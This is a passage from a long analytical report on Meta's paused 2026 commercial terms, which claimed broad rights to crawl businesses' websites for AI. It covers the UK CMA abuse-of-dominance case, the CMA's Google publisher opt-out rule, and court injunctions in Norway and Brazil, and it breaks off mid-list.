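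Publishers had more power together than Bamber's phrase suggests. No single local paper could have made Meta change its plans, but trade bodies, politicians, courts and regulators were all pressing the company before it gave way. That pressure still did not give publishers the ability to refuse. If Meta had ignored the protests, each publisher would have faced the original choice on 20 November.

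### Does Meta need the news?

Meta has long said that news matters little to its business. In February 2024 it announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers, worth an estimated A$70 million a year, saying people no longer came to its services for news. Publishers pointed to research showing that nearly half of Australians used social media to get news, according to *self deprecating and inconsistent* (2024), a University of Technology Sydney article.

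The two claims are compatible. Many people may see news on Facebook even if few go there for it, and most might keep using Facebook if the news vanished. Evidence from Canada supports Meta on that last point. In August 2023, Reuters reported tracking data from two analytics firms showing almost no change in how many Canadians used Facebook each day, or for how long, in the first weeks of the block.

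But this argument weakens Meta's defence against Bamber's charge. A publisher can bargain by threatening to leave only if its departure would hurt Meta. If Meta can lose a whole country's news without losing users, a local paper has almost nothing to bargain with. The falling referral figures are a better defence, because they suggest that publishers need Facebook less than they used to.

Meta's indifference to news in the Facebook feed is also weak evidence of how valuable news is to its AI products. UTS sees an inconsistency in Meta's deal to use Reuters content in its assistant's answers, which came months after Meta dropped its Australian news deals. Meta could reasonably say that the uses differ. Facebook can fill its feed with other posts, but an assistant needs news to answer a question about yesterday's election.

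Publishers' numbers need the same scrutiny. *Meta, the News Media Bargaining Code, and the Selective Innumeracy* (Bruns, 2024) criticised news executives for how they used figures about Meta during an Australian parliamentary inquiry.

### The $1.9 billion estimate

The estimate in the News/Media Alliance's letter that Meta owes American publishers $1.9 billion a year comes from *Paying for News*, a working paper by the economist Haaris Mateen and colleagues. The Alliance dates the paper to 2024, but a version was circulating in November 2023.

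Mateen and colleagues assume that a platform and publishers create value together. People spend time on Facebook partly because news is there, and Meta sells advertising against that time. They estimate how much of Facebook's American advertising revenue comes from users' attention to news, then split it equally between Meta and the publishers. Economic models of bargaining often start with an equal split when neither side can create the value alone. A payment of $1.9 billion therefore implies that news generated about $3.8 billion of Facebook's revenue.

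The amount Meta "owes" in the paper is an estimate of what a fair bargain would produce, not an unpaid debt. American law does not require Meta to pay for links or for posts that publishers put on Facebook themselves. When the paper was written, Congress was considering a bill to let publishers negotiate with platforms collectively.

Economists working for Meta reached almost the opposite result. NERA (2023), which Meta published on its own website in March of that year, examined the value that sharing news creates on Facebook. In the same line of work, Eisenach reported that news links made up less than 3 per cent of what users saw in their feeds and that publishers shared their work voluntarily because they benefited from it, and concluded that Meta would, in most cases, be willing to pay nothing.

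The main disagreement is about how much advertising revenue Meta would lose without news. Estimates based on the time people spend on news assume that Meta would lose the revenue from that time. If users looked at other posts instead and saw the same number of advertisements, Meta would lose very little. The Canadian usage data suggest that they would, which makes $1.9 billion look high. But those data cover only the first weeks of the block, and a platform without reliable news might lose users or advertisers over a longer period.

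Another objection is that a platform's revenue from news is not money taken from newspapers. *Breaking the news* (2023), published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, discusses the claim, promoted by the News Media Association, that platforms "free ride" on journalism. It attributes much of the industry's difficulty to competition from digital content, which gave readers and advertisers many more alternatives.

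The estimate is also out of date, and it is unclear whether the correct figure is now higher or lower. Meta's advertising revenue has grown since 2023, which would raise it. But Facebook has sent publishers fewer visits, and if that is because users now see less news, the share of revenue due to news has fallen.

The estimate is in some tension with the argument about dependence. The more valuable Facebook's audience is to publishers, the more they already receive from Meta in return for their posts, and the less Meta should owe them in cash. Publishers cannot easily argue that this audience is indispensable if it is valued at nothing in calculating what Meta owes. They can consistently argue that both sides gain and that Meta keeps too much of the gain.

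## What UK competition law can do, and what publishers asked of the government

A company can lawfully offer terms that its customers dislike, even when they have few alternatives. But two UK statutes limit what the most powerful companies can demand, and the CMA enforces both.

The Competition Act 1998 applies to firms in every industry. Chapter II prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, including by imposing "unfair trading conditions". To act against Meta under Chapter II, the CMA must show that Meta is dominant in a defined market and that its terms abuse that position. In such cases, the CMA usually investigates something the firm has already done.

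Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can instead set rules in advance, known as conduct requirements, but only for a firm it has designated as having strategic market status (SMS). The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, such as internet search, and a position of strategic significance. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA does not have to prove any abuse by a designated firm, but its rules must be proportionate and serve one of three aims, which SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* (2026) lists as fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency.

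Meta is easily large enough, but the CMA has not designated it. That leaves the 1998 Act.

### The case against Meta

CMA officials discussed the terms at a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 20 October. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, said the regulator had written to Meta the day before and would meet the company the next day. Tobitt (2026), in *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change*, reported that the CMA could take no formal action to stop the terms because it had not designated Meta. That limit applied only to the 2024 Act. The CMA could still act under the 1998 Act, which it used to open its case on 30 October.

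The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) names Meta Platforms, Inc., Facebook UK Limited and Facebook Ireland Limited, and says the case may extend to other companies in the group. The News Media Association and the Movement for an Open Web were among those who had complained. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the CMA also mentions exploitative terms for advertisers, so the case is not only about publishers.

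The CMA is examining Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions, so Meta could not end the case by taking down the October draft. The CMA could also look at Meta's existing permission to crawl advertisers' websites, including the training right that Southern reported. It has not specified which existing contracts it will examine, but it describes the subject broadly as Meta's commercial terms for businesses that use its platforms and services.

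The CMA plans to gather information quickly from Meta and others from October 2026 to January 2027. It calls these dates indicative, and January is not a deadline for a decision. After this stage, the CMA could close the case or issue a statement of objections, a formal document explaining why it provisionally thinks Meta has broken the law. Meta would have a chance to respond before any final decision. So far the CMA has made no finding on whether Meta is dominant or whether its terms are abusive.

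The CMA can also end a case by accepting binding promises from the company, as it did in an earlier case against Meta. The CMA was concerned that Meta was using data from businesses that advertised on its platforms to improve Facebook Marketplace, its classified advertising service, which competed with some of those businesses. In November 2023 Meta agreed to let competitors opt out of this use of their data. That case took almost two and a half years. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, has promised to work towards a "swift and satisfactory resolution" this time, and negotiated promises would probably achieve that sooner than a contested decision.

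While a case is open, the CMA can issue temporary orders, called interim measures, to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. It could have ordered Meta not to apply the new terms to British businesses on 20 November. The pause removed the urgency that such an order requires, but the CMA could reconsider if Meta set a new date before the case ended.

The maximum fine is 10 per cent of a group's worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the maximum for Meta would be roughly $20 billion. An actual fine would almost certainly be much smaller, because the CMA starts its calculation from a firm's UK sales in the affected market. Publishers could also rely on a finding against Meta when suing for damages.

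Meta told Reuters that there were "no grounds" for an investigation and pointed to its promise to consult, Stanciuc reports.

Separately from the case about the terms, the CMA is asking Meta about Meta One, a new subscription for businesses. The Federation of Small Businesses is worried about the effect on small firms that post external links on Facebook and Instagram without subscribing. The CMA has not decided whether to take formal action on Meta One.

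### When trading conditions are unfair

The 1998 Act does not define an unfair trading condition, so the test comes from past cases. Many of these are European, because the UK prohibition copies the EU's. British courts and the CMA must still generally follow EU court rulings from before the end of 2020, though they can depart from them for specified reasons. They can consider later EU decisions but do not have to follow them.

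The most useful old ruling for publishers also concerned copyright. SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for composers and songwriters, required its members to hand over all their rights in present and future works, and could keep those rights for five years after a member left. In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), the European Court of Justice said that a dominant society could not impose obligations that were unnecessary for its work and unfairly restricted members' freedom to use their copyright. Taking all present and future rights, without distinguishing between kinds of use, could be unfair. The court recognised that members had little choice about joining. It also accepted that a society needed enough rights to bargain with broadcasters, and left a Belgian court to decide whether SABAM had gone too far.

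Later cases put more emphasis on proportionality. Broadly, an authority asks whether the dominant firm imposed the condition, whether it harms the people who have to accept it, and whether the firm needs it for a legitimate purpose. Even a condition with a legitimate purpose can be unfair if a less burdensome one would have worked.

In November 2024, the European Commission applied this approach to Meta and fined it €798 million. Part of the decision concerned the same practice as the earlier CMA case. The Commission found that Meta had imposed unfair trading conditions on rival classified advertising services, because its terms let it use data from their advertisements to benefit Facebook Marketplace. Meta said it would appeal. The decision does not bind the CMA, but the facts are similar to the publishers' complaint. In both, businesses that needed Meta's advertising had to supply something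 that Meta could use to compete with them.

### Applying the test to the terms

The CMA has to define a market before it can decide whether Meta is dominant. Rijo notes that the CMA has not yet named one and suggests three possible markets: social media, display advertising, and businesses' access to audiences on Facebook and Instagram.

Display advertising would be the easiest market to measure. In 2020 the CMA found that Facebook had more than half of the UK market, and EU case law normally presumes dominance when a company has a lasting share above 50 per cent. The figure is old, though, and a newspaper with a Facebook Page but no advertising account is not a customer in that market.

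Defining the market as access to audiences would fit the publishers' complaint better but would be harder to defend. Meta could reply that newspapers also find readers through Google, YouTube, TikTok and newsletters. In November 2025, an American judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The CMA would need to show that British publishers could not replace their Facebook audience, and evidence such as the Canadian news block would be useful for this.

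If the CMA established that Meta was dominant, it would have little trouble showing that Meta had dictated the terms, because Meta wrote them alone and would have treated continued use as acceptance. Publishers' agreement would not be a defence, because the law against unfair conditions exists to protect customers who feel they have to agree.

Meta could instead point out that it never imposed the October terms on any business. This is probably its best answer to a case about those drafts, but it does not help with the existing terms. Meta also expects to show publishers a new draft in early 2027, which would give the CMA a current proposal to examine.

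The next step is to show harm. Under the first draft, the Harwick Courier, the invented newspaper from earlier sections, would have licensed its whole website, including future articles, for free. This is close to what the court criticised in *SABAM*.

Meta would point out that SABAM took the rights themselves, so a composer could no longer license a song to anyone else, whereas the Courier would still have been free to license its articles to others. Meta could also argue that the second draft's limit to advertising and business products removed most of the harm, though the draft did not define those products.

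Meta's case looks weakest on necessity. Checking the prices on a shop's website is a legitimate purpose, but it does not require a newspaper's entire output. Meta's Ad Creative Generative AI Terms are much narrower, and Meta would have to explain why similar limits would not have worked in the Commercial Terms.

Simplicity is a weak reason for a firm to take rights it does not need, though Meta might argue that one broad clause is simpler than many narrow ones. Meta could also point to robots.txt, though it had not promised in the contract to obey the file.

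Finally, Meta could describe the licence as part of what businesses give in return for a free service. It is entitled to earn something from Pages, and no rule requires it to charge in money. The CMA could respond that what a business gives up bears no relation to what it receives. A national newspaper and a bakery would each get a free Page, but the newspaper would give up far more. The CMA could show that Meta had demanded content unconnected with the service it was providing. It would not necessarily have to work out what the journalism was worth, as it might in an excessive pricing case.

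Publishers have a good argument that the first draft was broader than Meta needed, but their argument about the second draft is weaker. The case could fail before reaching either argument if the CMA cannot define a market in which Meta is dominant.

### What designation allows: the rules for Google

The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first conduct requirement under the 2024 Act, which concerns how Google uses publishers' content in AI. Publishers had complained that they needed to let Google's crawler in to appear in search results, but had too little control over whether Google also used their content in AI products. They now make a similar complaint about Meta.

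The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from its generative AI. The controls must cover both training and grounding (using retrieved material to support an AI's answer). They apply to AI features inside search, such as the AI Overviews that appear above the ordinary results, and to separate products such as the Gemini assistant. Google must not rank publishers lower in the ordinary search results, or otherwise penalise them, for opting out. It also must not bypass their choice by obtaining the content from another source.

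Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. The Courier can now insist on a control that keeps its news section out of AI Overviews but leaves its events listings in. From 3 March 2027, Google must also offer that choice for individual pages. Google had told the CMA that page-level controls would require constant recrawling. The CMA found no evidence of this, but gave Google three extra months to build them.

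Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British website owners on the day the CMA imposed the rule, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). A site that uses the switch gets no visits from Google's AI features, but its ordinary search ranking does not suffer. Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. The CMA's rule covers only AI output shown to people in the UK, but publishers anywhere can benefit from it.

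The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to tell publishers how it uses their content, give them figures on how users engage with that content in AI search features, and attribute it clearly. Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months for the first year. Later in June, the CMA added rules on fair ranking and on users' ability to transfer their search data.

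The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives its reasons for the rule, records that some publishers asked for an opt-in system, under which Google would need permission before using their content. The CMA kept the opt-out. Google does not have to remove content it added to its models before a publisher opted out, and it can still use open-source datasets that contain the publisher's work.

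Many publishers also wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, but the CMA chose controls instead. Meta separates some of its crawlers by choice, and no comparable rule requires it to continue.

The CMA also did not require Google to pay publishers. It expects the opt-out to strengthen their position in negotiations, because Google will have more reason to offer something for content they can withhold. Some publishers replied that AI Overviews are now so prominent that opting out was not a realistic option. In a July letter to the Lords committee, Cardell wrote that the CMA would monitor the effect on payments and was ready to work on "payment for content if needed".

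Google objected that the rule could restrict it more heavily than its closest AI rivals. The CMA said that it was dealing with problems that arise from Google's position in search, which its rivals do not share. Google also warned that publishers could free-ride if they were allowed to refuse training but accept grounding in its products outside search, since they would benefit from visits without helping to build the models. The CMA did not require separate choices for training and grounding in those products.

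A similar rule for Meta would let a newspaper keep its Facebook Page while refusing to license its website. It could also stop Meta from showing the newspaper's posts to fewer people because the newspaper refused. For Google, the CMA relied on its power to stop a designated firm from requiring or encouraging customers to use one of its products alongside another. The 2024 Act also allows rules that require fair and reasonable terms or prevent unfair uses of data, and either kind would fit Meta's terms at least as well.

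### What publishers asked ministers to do

The News Media Association wants the government to support the CMA in using its powers under the 2024 Act to challenge Meta's terms. Its chief executive, Theo Bamber, told Brooker that the CMA was "the best placed regulator in the world to compel Meta to change course" but needed ministers' support. Bamber wanted that support to be "very public and full-throated".

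Five days before the interview appeared, the CMA had explained that it was not using those powers because it had not given Meta strategic market status. Its powers under the 2024 Act over firms without that status are limited. Public support from ministers would not change Meta's status, because the CMA, not the government, designates firms.

The request makes more sense as a call for the CMA to designate Meta. The CMA says that it keeps possible candidates under review and that its board will consider the next set of proposals in spring 2027. The CMA chose that date itself, and under the Act it can start an investigation into a firm's status whenever it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the firm. Staffing may be one reason to wait, since the CMA is already investigating Microsoft's business software and expects to make a final decision in February.

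Designation would also be slow. The table shows how long the CMA took to reach each stage with Google, and when it would reach them with Meta if it opened an investigation in April 2027 and worked at the same pace.

| Stage | Google search | Meta, at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| CMA opens its investigation | January 2025 | April 2027 |
| CMA designates the firm | October 2025 | January 2028 |
| CMA proposes a rule on publishers' content | January 2026 | April 2028 |
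| CMA imposes the rule | June 2026 | September 2028 |
| Most of the rule takes effect | December 2026 | March 2029 |

The CMA might move faster with Meta, because it has already designed one rule of this kind and could start work on another before designating the company. But no such rule could be ready in time for Meta's next draft. The CMA said it was using the 1998 Act because the matter was urgent.

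Ministers can still influence the CMA by issuing a strategic steer, a statement of priorities that it must consider but need not follow. Their May 2025 steer emphasised economic growth and investment. A few months earlier, they had replaced the CMA's chair because they wanted it to do more for growth. Publishers could therefore reasonably worry that the CMA might hesitate to take on a large American company without a clear sign of support from ministers.

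If ministers' support for the CMA went as far as demanding a particular result, Meta could argue in court that the CMA had given in to political pressure instead of weighing the evidence. Ministers could avoid this by saying they would back the CMA's independent decision, whatever it was, and by giving it enough staff to investigate Meta alongside its other work. The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the News Media Association's request.

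## How courts and authorities elsewhere responded

A court in Oslo ordered Meta not to introduce the new terms two days before the CMA opened its case. A court in São Paulo made a broader order on 3 November. Both orders are interim injunctions, so neither court has made a final ruling on whether Meta's terms are lawful. In the European Union and the United States, Meta faced complaints, questions and letters, but no binding order.

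### What an interim injunction decides

An interim injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something, or to stop doing it, until the court decides the underlying dispute. Courts grant these orders because a full case can take years, and by then the harm may be impossible to undo.

At a civil trial, the claimant must show that its case is more likely than not right, after both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. A judge considering an interim injunction sees much less evidence and also considers what would happen if the claimant had to wait for a trial.

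Countries differ on how strong the claim must look at that stage. Since *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), English courts have generally required only a serious question to be tried. They then ask whether money could make up for the harm and which side would suffer more from a mistaken order. American federal courts are stricter. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the claimant must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Brazilian law requires the claimant to show that it probably has the right it claims and that delay risks harm.

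In Norway, the claimant must normally show that its claim is probable and that it needs protection now. This is formally the same standard of proof as at trial, but the judge applies it to the evidence the parties can gather in a few days, and can relax it when delay would be dangerous.

Suppose the Harwick Courier, the invented newspaper from earlier sections, had asked for an injunction in October. It could have argued that once Meta had trained a model on its reporting, the articles would be hard to remove and the loss hard to price. Meta would have lost little by waiting, because its existing terms would have stayed in force. A judge could therefore have thought an injunction sensible without being sure who would win at trial.

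Claimants also have to act quickly. The German competition lawyer Thomas Höppner told Nieman Lab that Meta's three-week delay might have been a way to reduce the risk of injunctions (cited in Colliander, 2026, *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*). Judges can decide a case is not urgent if claimants have waited too long. Courts in parts of Germany, for example, expect an application within about a month of the claimant learning of the problem. A publisher there that read about the terms on 15 October and waited for them to start before applying would have been in time on 30 October, but probably too late on 20 November.

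### Norway

On 27 October, Tomter and Aasen (2026) reported in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* that ten Norwegian media organisations were asking the Oslo District Court to stop the terms until a court had assessed whether they were lawful. The applicants included the public broadcaster NRK, where Tomter and Aasen work, its commercial rival TV 2, the newspaper groups Schibsted and Amedia, and the news agency NTB. The Associated Press counted 180 companies, probably because several of the ten are groups that own many newspapers.

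The publishers' trade body, MBL, coordinated the case. Its chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, called Meta's conduct an abuse of a dominant position. Norway's Competition Act forbids such abuse in much the same words as EU law, and gives imposing unreasonable business terms as an example.

NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, said the broadcaster could not simply close its accounts because it has a duty to reach the public and the media had come to depend on Meta's platforms to do so. He also objected that NRK's websites contain material whose rights belong to others. According to Colliander, NTB doesn't publish directly on Facebook or Instagram, but several of the agency's customers do and can post its stories there. Meta could therefore have claimed permission to use NTB's work through a contract that NTB had never accepted.

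The court ruled for the publishers on 28 October. Mediebedriftene's (MBL's) own announcement, *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), dates the application and the ruling to the same week. 28 October was a Wednesday, so the court took three days at most. Norwegian courts can decide such applications without an oral hearing when delay would be dangerous. If the Oslo court did this, Meta can demand a hearing afterwards.

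Buchanan reports that Vindfeld said the court had accepted both main elements of the alleged abuse, that Meta was dominant and that its terms were unreasonable. But this is the winning side's summary, and it does not specify the market in which Meta is dominant. A competition authority can spend months on that question. The court took three days, so its view can only be provisional, and Meta could contest it at trial.

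The court's order, as quoted in ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026), forbids Meta Platforms Ireland Limited from implementing the change to its commercial terms until a court has decided, with final legal effect, whether the change is lawful. The ban therefore has no fixed end date, and a first ruling at trial might not end it, because that ruling could be appealed.

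Taken literally, that sentence stops the whole revision of the Commercial Terms, because it does not single out the crawling paragraph or limit the ban to news publishers. But a civil order normally protects only the parties that asked for it, so a business outside the case, such as a Norwegian bakery, probably could not enforce this one. The sentence also does not mention the advertising terms or Meta's crawling of public web pages, and the order did not require Meta to make any of the three promises the publishers had demanded.

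Meta can appeal, or ask the court to lift the interim order because circumstances have changed. The publishers would have to bring a full lawsuit to get a final ruling, and the court can set them a deadline for doing so. If it turns out that they had no valid claim, Norwegian law requires them to compensate Meta for its losses from the order, even if they acted in good faith. Those losses would probably be small, because Meta itself paused the terms eight days later.

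### Brazil

Trade associations representing newspapers (ANJ), radio and television broadcasters (ABERT) and magazine publishers (ANER) sued Meta in Brazil. On 3 November, Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of the 44th Civil Court of São Paulo granted them an injunction, according to Gama's (2026) account, *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, which ANJ published.

The injunction has three parts:

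- It suspends part of the new Commercial Terms.
- It forbids Meta to collect or use the members' content without authorisation, including to develop and train AI.
- It requires Meta to keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working, and not to punish them for refusing the terms.

Meta must pay R$1 million for each day it disobeys, up to R$100 million. At recent exchange rates, that maximum is roughly what Meta earned in an hour in 2025. The fine alone would hardly deter the company, but Brazilian judges can raise it if it proves too low.

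Although Gama's account comes from a claimant, other reports support its main points. Diário do Nordeste's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização no Brasil* (2026) describes the same ban on unauthorised collection and use, and Abrão's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026) gives the same daily fine. The news agency AFP saw the decision. Jornal Económico's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) stresses that the decision is precautionary and not final. It lasts until the court decides the case.

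According to Gama, the judge found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse, and emphasised that copying protected works and exploiting them commercially requires the owners' authorisation. Brazil's copyright statute requires that authorisation to be "prior and express" and requires courts to interpret copyright agreements narrowly. Under such a law, Meta would struggle to argue that a newspaper had licensed its website by continuing to post on Facebook.

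The contractual argument concerned how Meta sought agreement. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, describes the suspended provision as a clause in a *contrato de adesão* that required account holders to authorise data collection to keep their accounts. A *contrato de adesão* is a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. Brazilian law gives the weaker party some protection in such contracts, including by voiding clauses in which that party waives in advance rights that follow from the nature of the deal.

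The São Paulo court's order is broader than the Oslo court's injunction. Both stop Meta from changing a contract, but the Brazilian order also forbids copying, whatever contract is in force. If meta-externalagent, Meta's crawler for AI training, collected articles today from an ANJ member that had never agreed to this, Meta could be in breach of the Brazilian order. The same visit in Norway would not violate the injunction.

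Meta could still dispute what counts as authorisation under the ban. A newspaper that buys ads has accepted terms that already let Meta crawl its domain, and Meta might argue that this is enough. It might also cite a robots.txt file that lets its crawler in, though a file that merely fails to exclude a crawler hardly fits the requirement of "prior and express" consent. The injunction protects only outlets that belong to the three associations, so any other news site would have to bring its own case.

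### The complaint in Brussels

The Movement for an Open Web, whose complaint helped start the CMA case, also complained to the European Commission. It argued that the terms could give Meta broad rights to use businesses' content for AI, and asked both regulators for interim measures to suspend the terms while they investigated. The group's co-founder, Tim Cowen, said businesses could have to sign away rights to their content "with no means of opting out" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms*). Meta again pointed to robots.txt.

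The complaint fits Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, which bans abuse of dominance. The UK modelled its own ban on that article, so the Commission would face largely the same questions as the CMA.

Interim measures are harder to get. Under the EU's antitrust rules, the Commission must first find a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Evidence that individual newspapers would lose money might not be enough. The Commission has rarely used this power. In 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract clauses, its first such order in 18 years.

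### Gatekeeper duties

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives the Commission another way to act. This 2022 law sets rules for very large platforms called gatekeepers, and the Commission designated Meta a gatekeeper in September 2023. As with strategic market status in the UK, the Commission can enforce the rules without proving dominance or abuse. Unlike the UK regime, the DMA itself sets out most of the duties, so they already apply to Meta.

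The most relevant duty is in Article 6(12), which requires a gatekeeper to give business users access to its social networks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions. Under the law's preamble, a condition is unfair if it creates an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users, or gives the gatekeeper an advantage out of proportion to the service it provides.

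Publishers could make a good case under that test, because a licence to a newspaper's whole website, as a general condition of keeping a free Page, looks out of proportion to the service. Meta could answer that it offered everyone the same terms, but that addresses discrimination, not fairness. However, Article 6(12) covers only social networks, app stores and search engines, not Meta's advertising service or WhatsApp, so the Commission could not use it against every part of the terms.

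Another rule, Article 6(2), would help publishers less. It stops a gatekeeper from competing with business users by using non-public data that they generate or provide on its platform, but most journalism is public, and a newspaper does not provide its subscriber archive through Facebook.

The DMA also has its own interim measures, and their test suits publishers better because harm to newspapers would count directly. The Commission must first open formal proceedings, then find a likely breach and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users. It has already been willing to apply Article 6(12) to a dispute about news. In November 2025 it opened a case against Google, partly under that article, over how Google ranks publishers' sites in search.

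So far the Commission has promised less than publishers wanted. It told Reuters it would assess the complaint under its normal procedures. Buchanan reports that after Meta postponed the terms, Sara Simonini, a spokeswoman for the Commission, said it was determined to make Meta follow EU law. She mentioned the ban on abuse and gatekeepers' duty to offer businesses fair terms. She added that the Commission had used the EU's AI Act to ask some unnamed AI providers for details of their training material. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings over the terms.

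### Appeals to national authorities

Two German publishers' associations, BDZV for newspapers and MVFP for magazines, also objected that week. They called on regulators to pause the terms before the original deadline of 30 October, according to a headline in Tameez's timeline.

German publishers have an unusually suitable law. Since 2021, section 19a of Germany's competition act has let the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, restrict firms that it considers to be of "paramount significance" across markets. The authority put Meta in that category in 2022. It can forbid such a firm to demand disproportionate benefits for handling another company's offerings, and the statute's examples include demanding data or rights that the firm does not strictly need to present those offerings. Facebook needs a headline, a picture and a link to show a newspaper's story, not a licence to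 the newspaper's whole website. But the Bundeskartellamt would have to adopt a decision before it could stop Meta, and Tameez's account of official action up to 5 November includes none from Germany.

In Sweden, publishers' complaints led to an investigation. *Meta backar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a media company complained to the Swedish Competition Authority on 19 October and that others followed on four later dates. They argued that Meta dominates the Swedish market for distributing news through social media and asked for a temporary order against the terms.

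The authority closed the case on 10 November without hearing from Meta. It said there was no longer any conduct to stop. It also noted that the Commission was handling similar complaints, and under EU rules the Commission is usually best placed to act when conduct affects competition in more than three member states. The authority took no position on whether the terms were lawful and can reopen the case if Meta brings them back. Nobody can appeal against the closure, but an affected company can bring its own case against Meta in Sweden's Patent and Market Court.

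### The United States

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sided with the publishers in late October and wrote separately to Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms. Schiff called the terms "a gross abuse of Meta's power". The letters had no legal force, but both senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, which deals with competition and copyright law and could question Meta's executives at a hearing.

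As of 3 November, the Associated Press had found no sign of an American lawsuit over the terms. Tameez's roundup two days later mentions the senators' letters but no action by a federal agency or a state.

Differences in the law help explain why. American antitrust law has no general ban on unfair trading conditions. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that a monopolist does not break the law merely by charging monopoly prices. A publisher would have to show that Meta had gained or protected its power by harming competition. A federal judge had rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta a year earlier. The outcome of a copyright claim would be uncertain because the law on fair use is unsettled.

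Timing was also a problem, because Meta had not copied anything under the new terms before 20 November. A publisher could have asked for a ruling in advance, but American courts require a concrete and imminent threat, and Meta had promised to consult before changing anything.

### Speed, theory and force

The table counts from Nieman Lab's first report on 15 October.

| Place | Legal theory | Furthest step taken | Does it bind Meta? |
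|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Abuse of dominance | Injunction after 13 days | Yes, until a final ruling on the change |
| Brazil | Copyright and contractual abuse | Injunction after 19 days | Yes, with daily fines |
| United Kingdom | Abuse of dominance | Case opened after 15 days | No order so far |
| European Union | Abuse of dominance, possibly also the DMA | Talks with Meta and review of complaints | No |
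| Sweden | Abuse of dominance | Case closed after 26 days | No |
| United States | None tested | Senators' letters in late October | No |

The two courts could act quickly because they only had to decide whether particular claimants needed temporary protection. A competition authority has to build a case that will survive an appeal, and its decision may change the terms for every business user. If the CMA or the Commission eventually rules against Meta, the bakery and the charity could benefit along with the newspapers.

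Brazil's order is the broader of the two largely because it rests on copyright law, which treats unauthorised copying as the wrong. That gave the judge a reason to restrict Meta's crawling as well as its demand for a licence. The other order rests on competition law, where the wrong is the demand itself and the obvious remedy is to stop it. The copyright theory may not succeed elsewhere, however, since a California court could hear the same complaint and find that the copying was fair use.

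Whether a response was legally binding was also a poor indicator of how much it influenced Meta. Meta first postponed the terms on 23 October, after regulators had asked questions but issued no orders. The final pause came two days after the Brazilian injunction, but Meta has not attributed it to either court.

Neither injunction would have stopped Meta from introducing the terms in other countries on 20 November. Meta already treats news differently in Canada, so it could have set separate terms for Norway and Brazil. American publishers, who had protested as strongly as publishers elsewhere, would then have had only the senators' letters to support them.

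## What the pause changes and what it leaves in place

Apart from the injunctions in Norway and Brazil, only Meta's own decision is keeping the October terms out of force. News reports have called that decision a delay, a pause and a withdrawal, which would protect publishers to different degrees.

### Postponing, pausing, withdrawing and committing

A company that postpones new terms keeps the text and changes the date. If it pauses them indefinitely, it removes the date but keeps the proposal open. If it withdraws them, it abandons the proposal, though it can make a similar one later. A binding commitment restricts what the company can do later because someone else can enforce it. It might be a contract clause, a court settlement or a set of promises that a regulator formally accepts. In the UK, the CMA can ask a court to enforce promises it has accepted in a competition case.

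| Date | What Meta announced | What kind of step it was |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Narrower wording on the use of scraped content | A change of text, with the same start date |
| 23 October | A start on 20 November instead of 30 October | Postponement |
| 28 October | No plan to change its policies "without a full consultation" | A pledge to consult, with a further postponement if needed |
| 5 November | The updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026" | Indefinite pause |
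| 18 November | Consultation, then a revised draft in early 2027 | A plan to replace the October draft, with the pause still in place |

Relaying Nieman Lab's reporting, Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback* that Meta changed only the date on 23 October. The date was briefly unclear because Meta's UK preview page still showed 30 October that evening, as Rijo (2026) found in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*.

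Stone's post of 28 October went further, but a publisher would have struggled to enforce it. American courts sometimes hold a company to a clear promise that others reasonably relied on, but Stone did not specify which groups Meta would consult or for how long. English law is even less helpful, because since *Combe v Combe* (1951) a party can generally use such a promise to defend itself but not to sue.

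The proposal was still pending even after Meta removed the preview page on 5 November, because the company's notice ruled out only one start date.

Meta has since said it will revise the draft. Bringing back the October wording unchanged would now embarrass the company, but it has made no commitment that would prevent this.

### A publisher's position during the pause

The pause applies to planned changes to four contracts:

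- the Commercial Terms, which cover every business user
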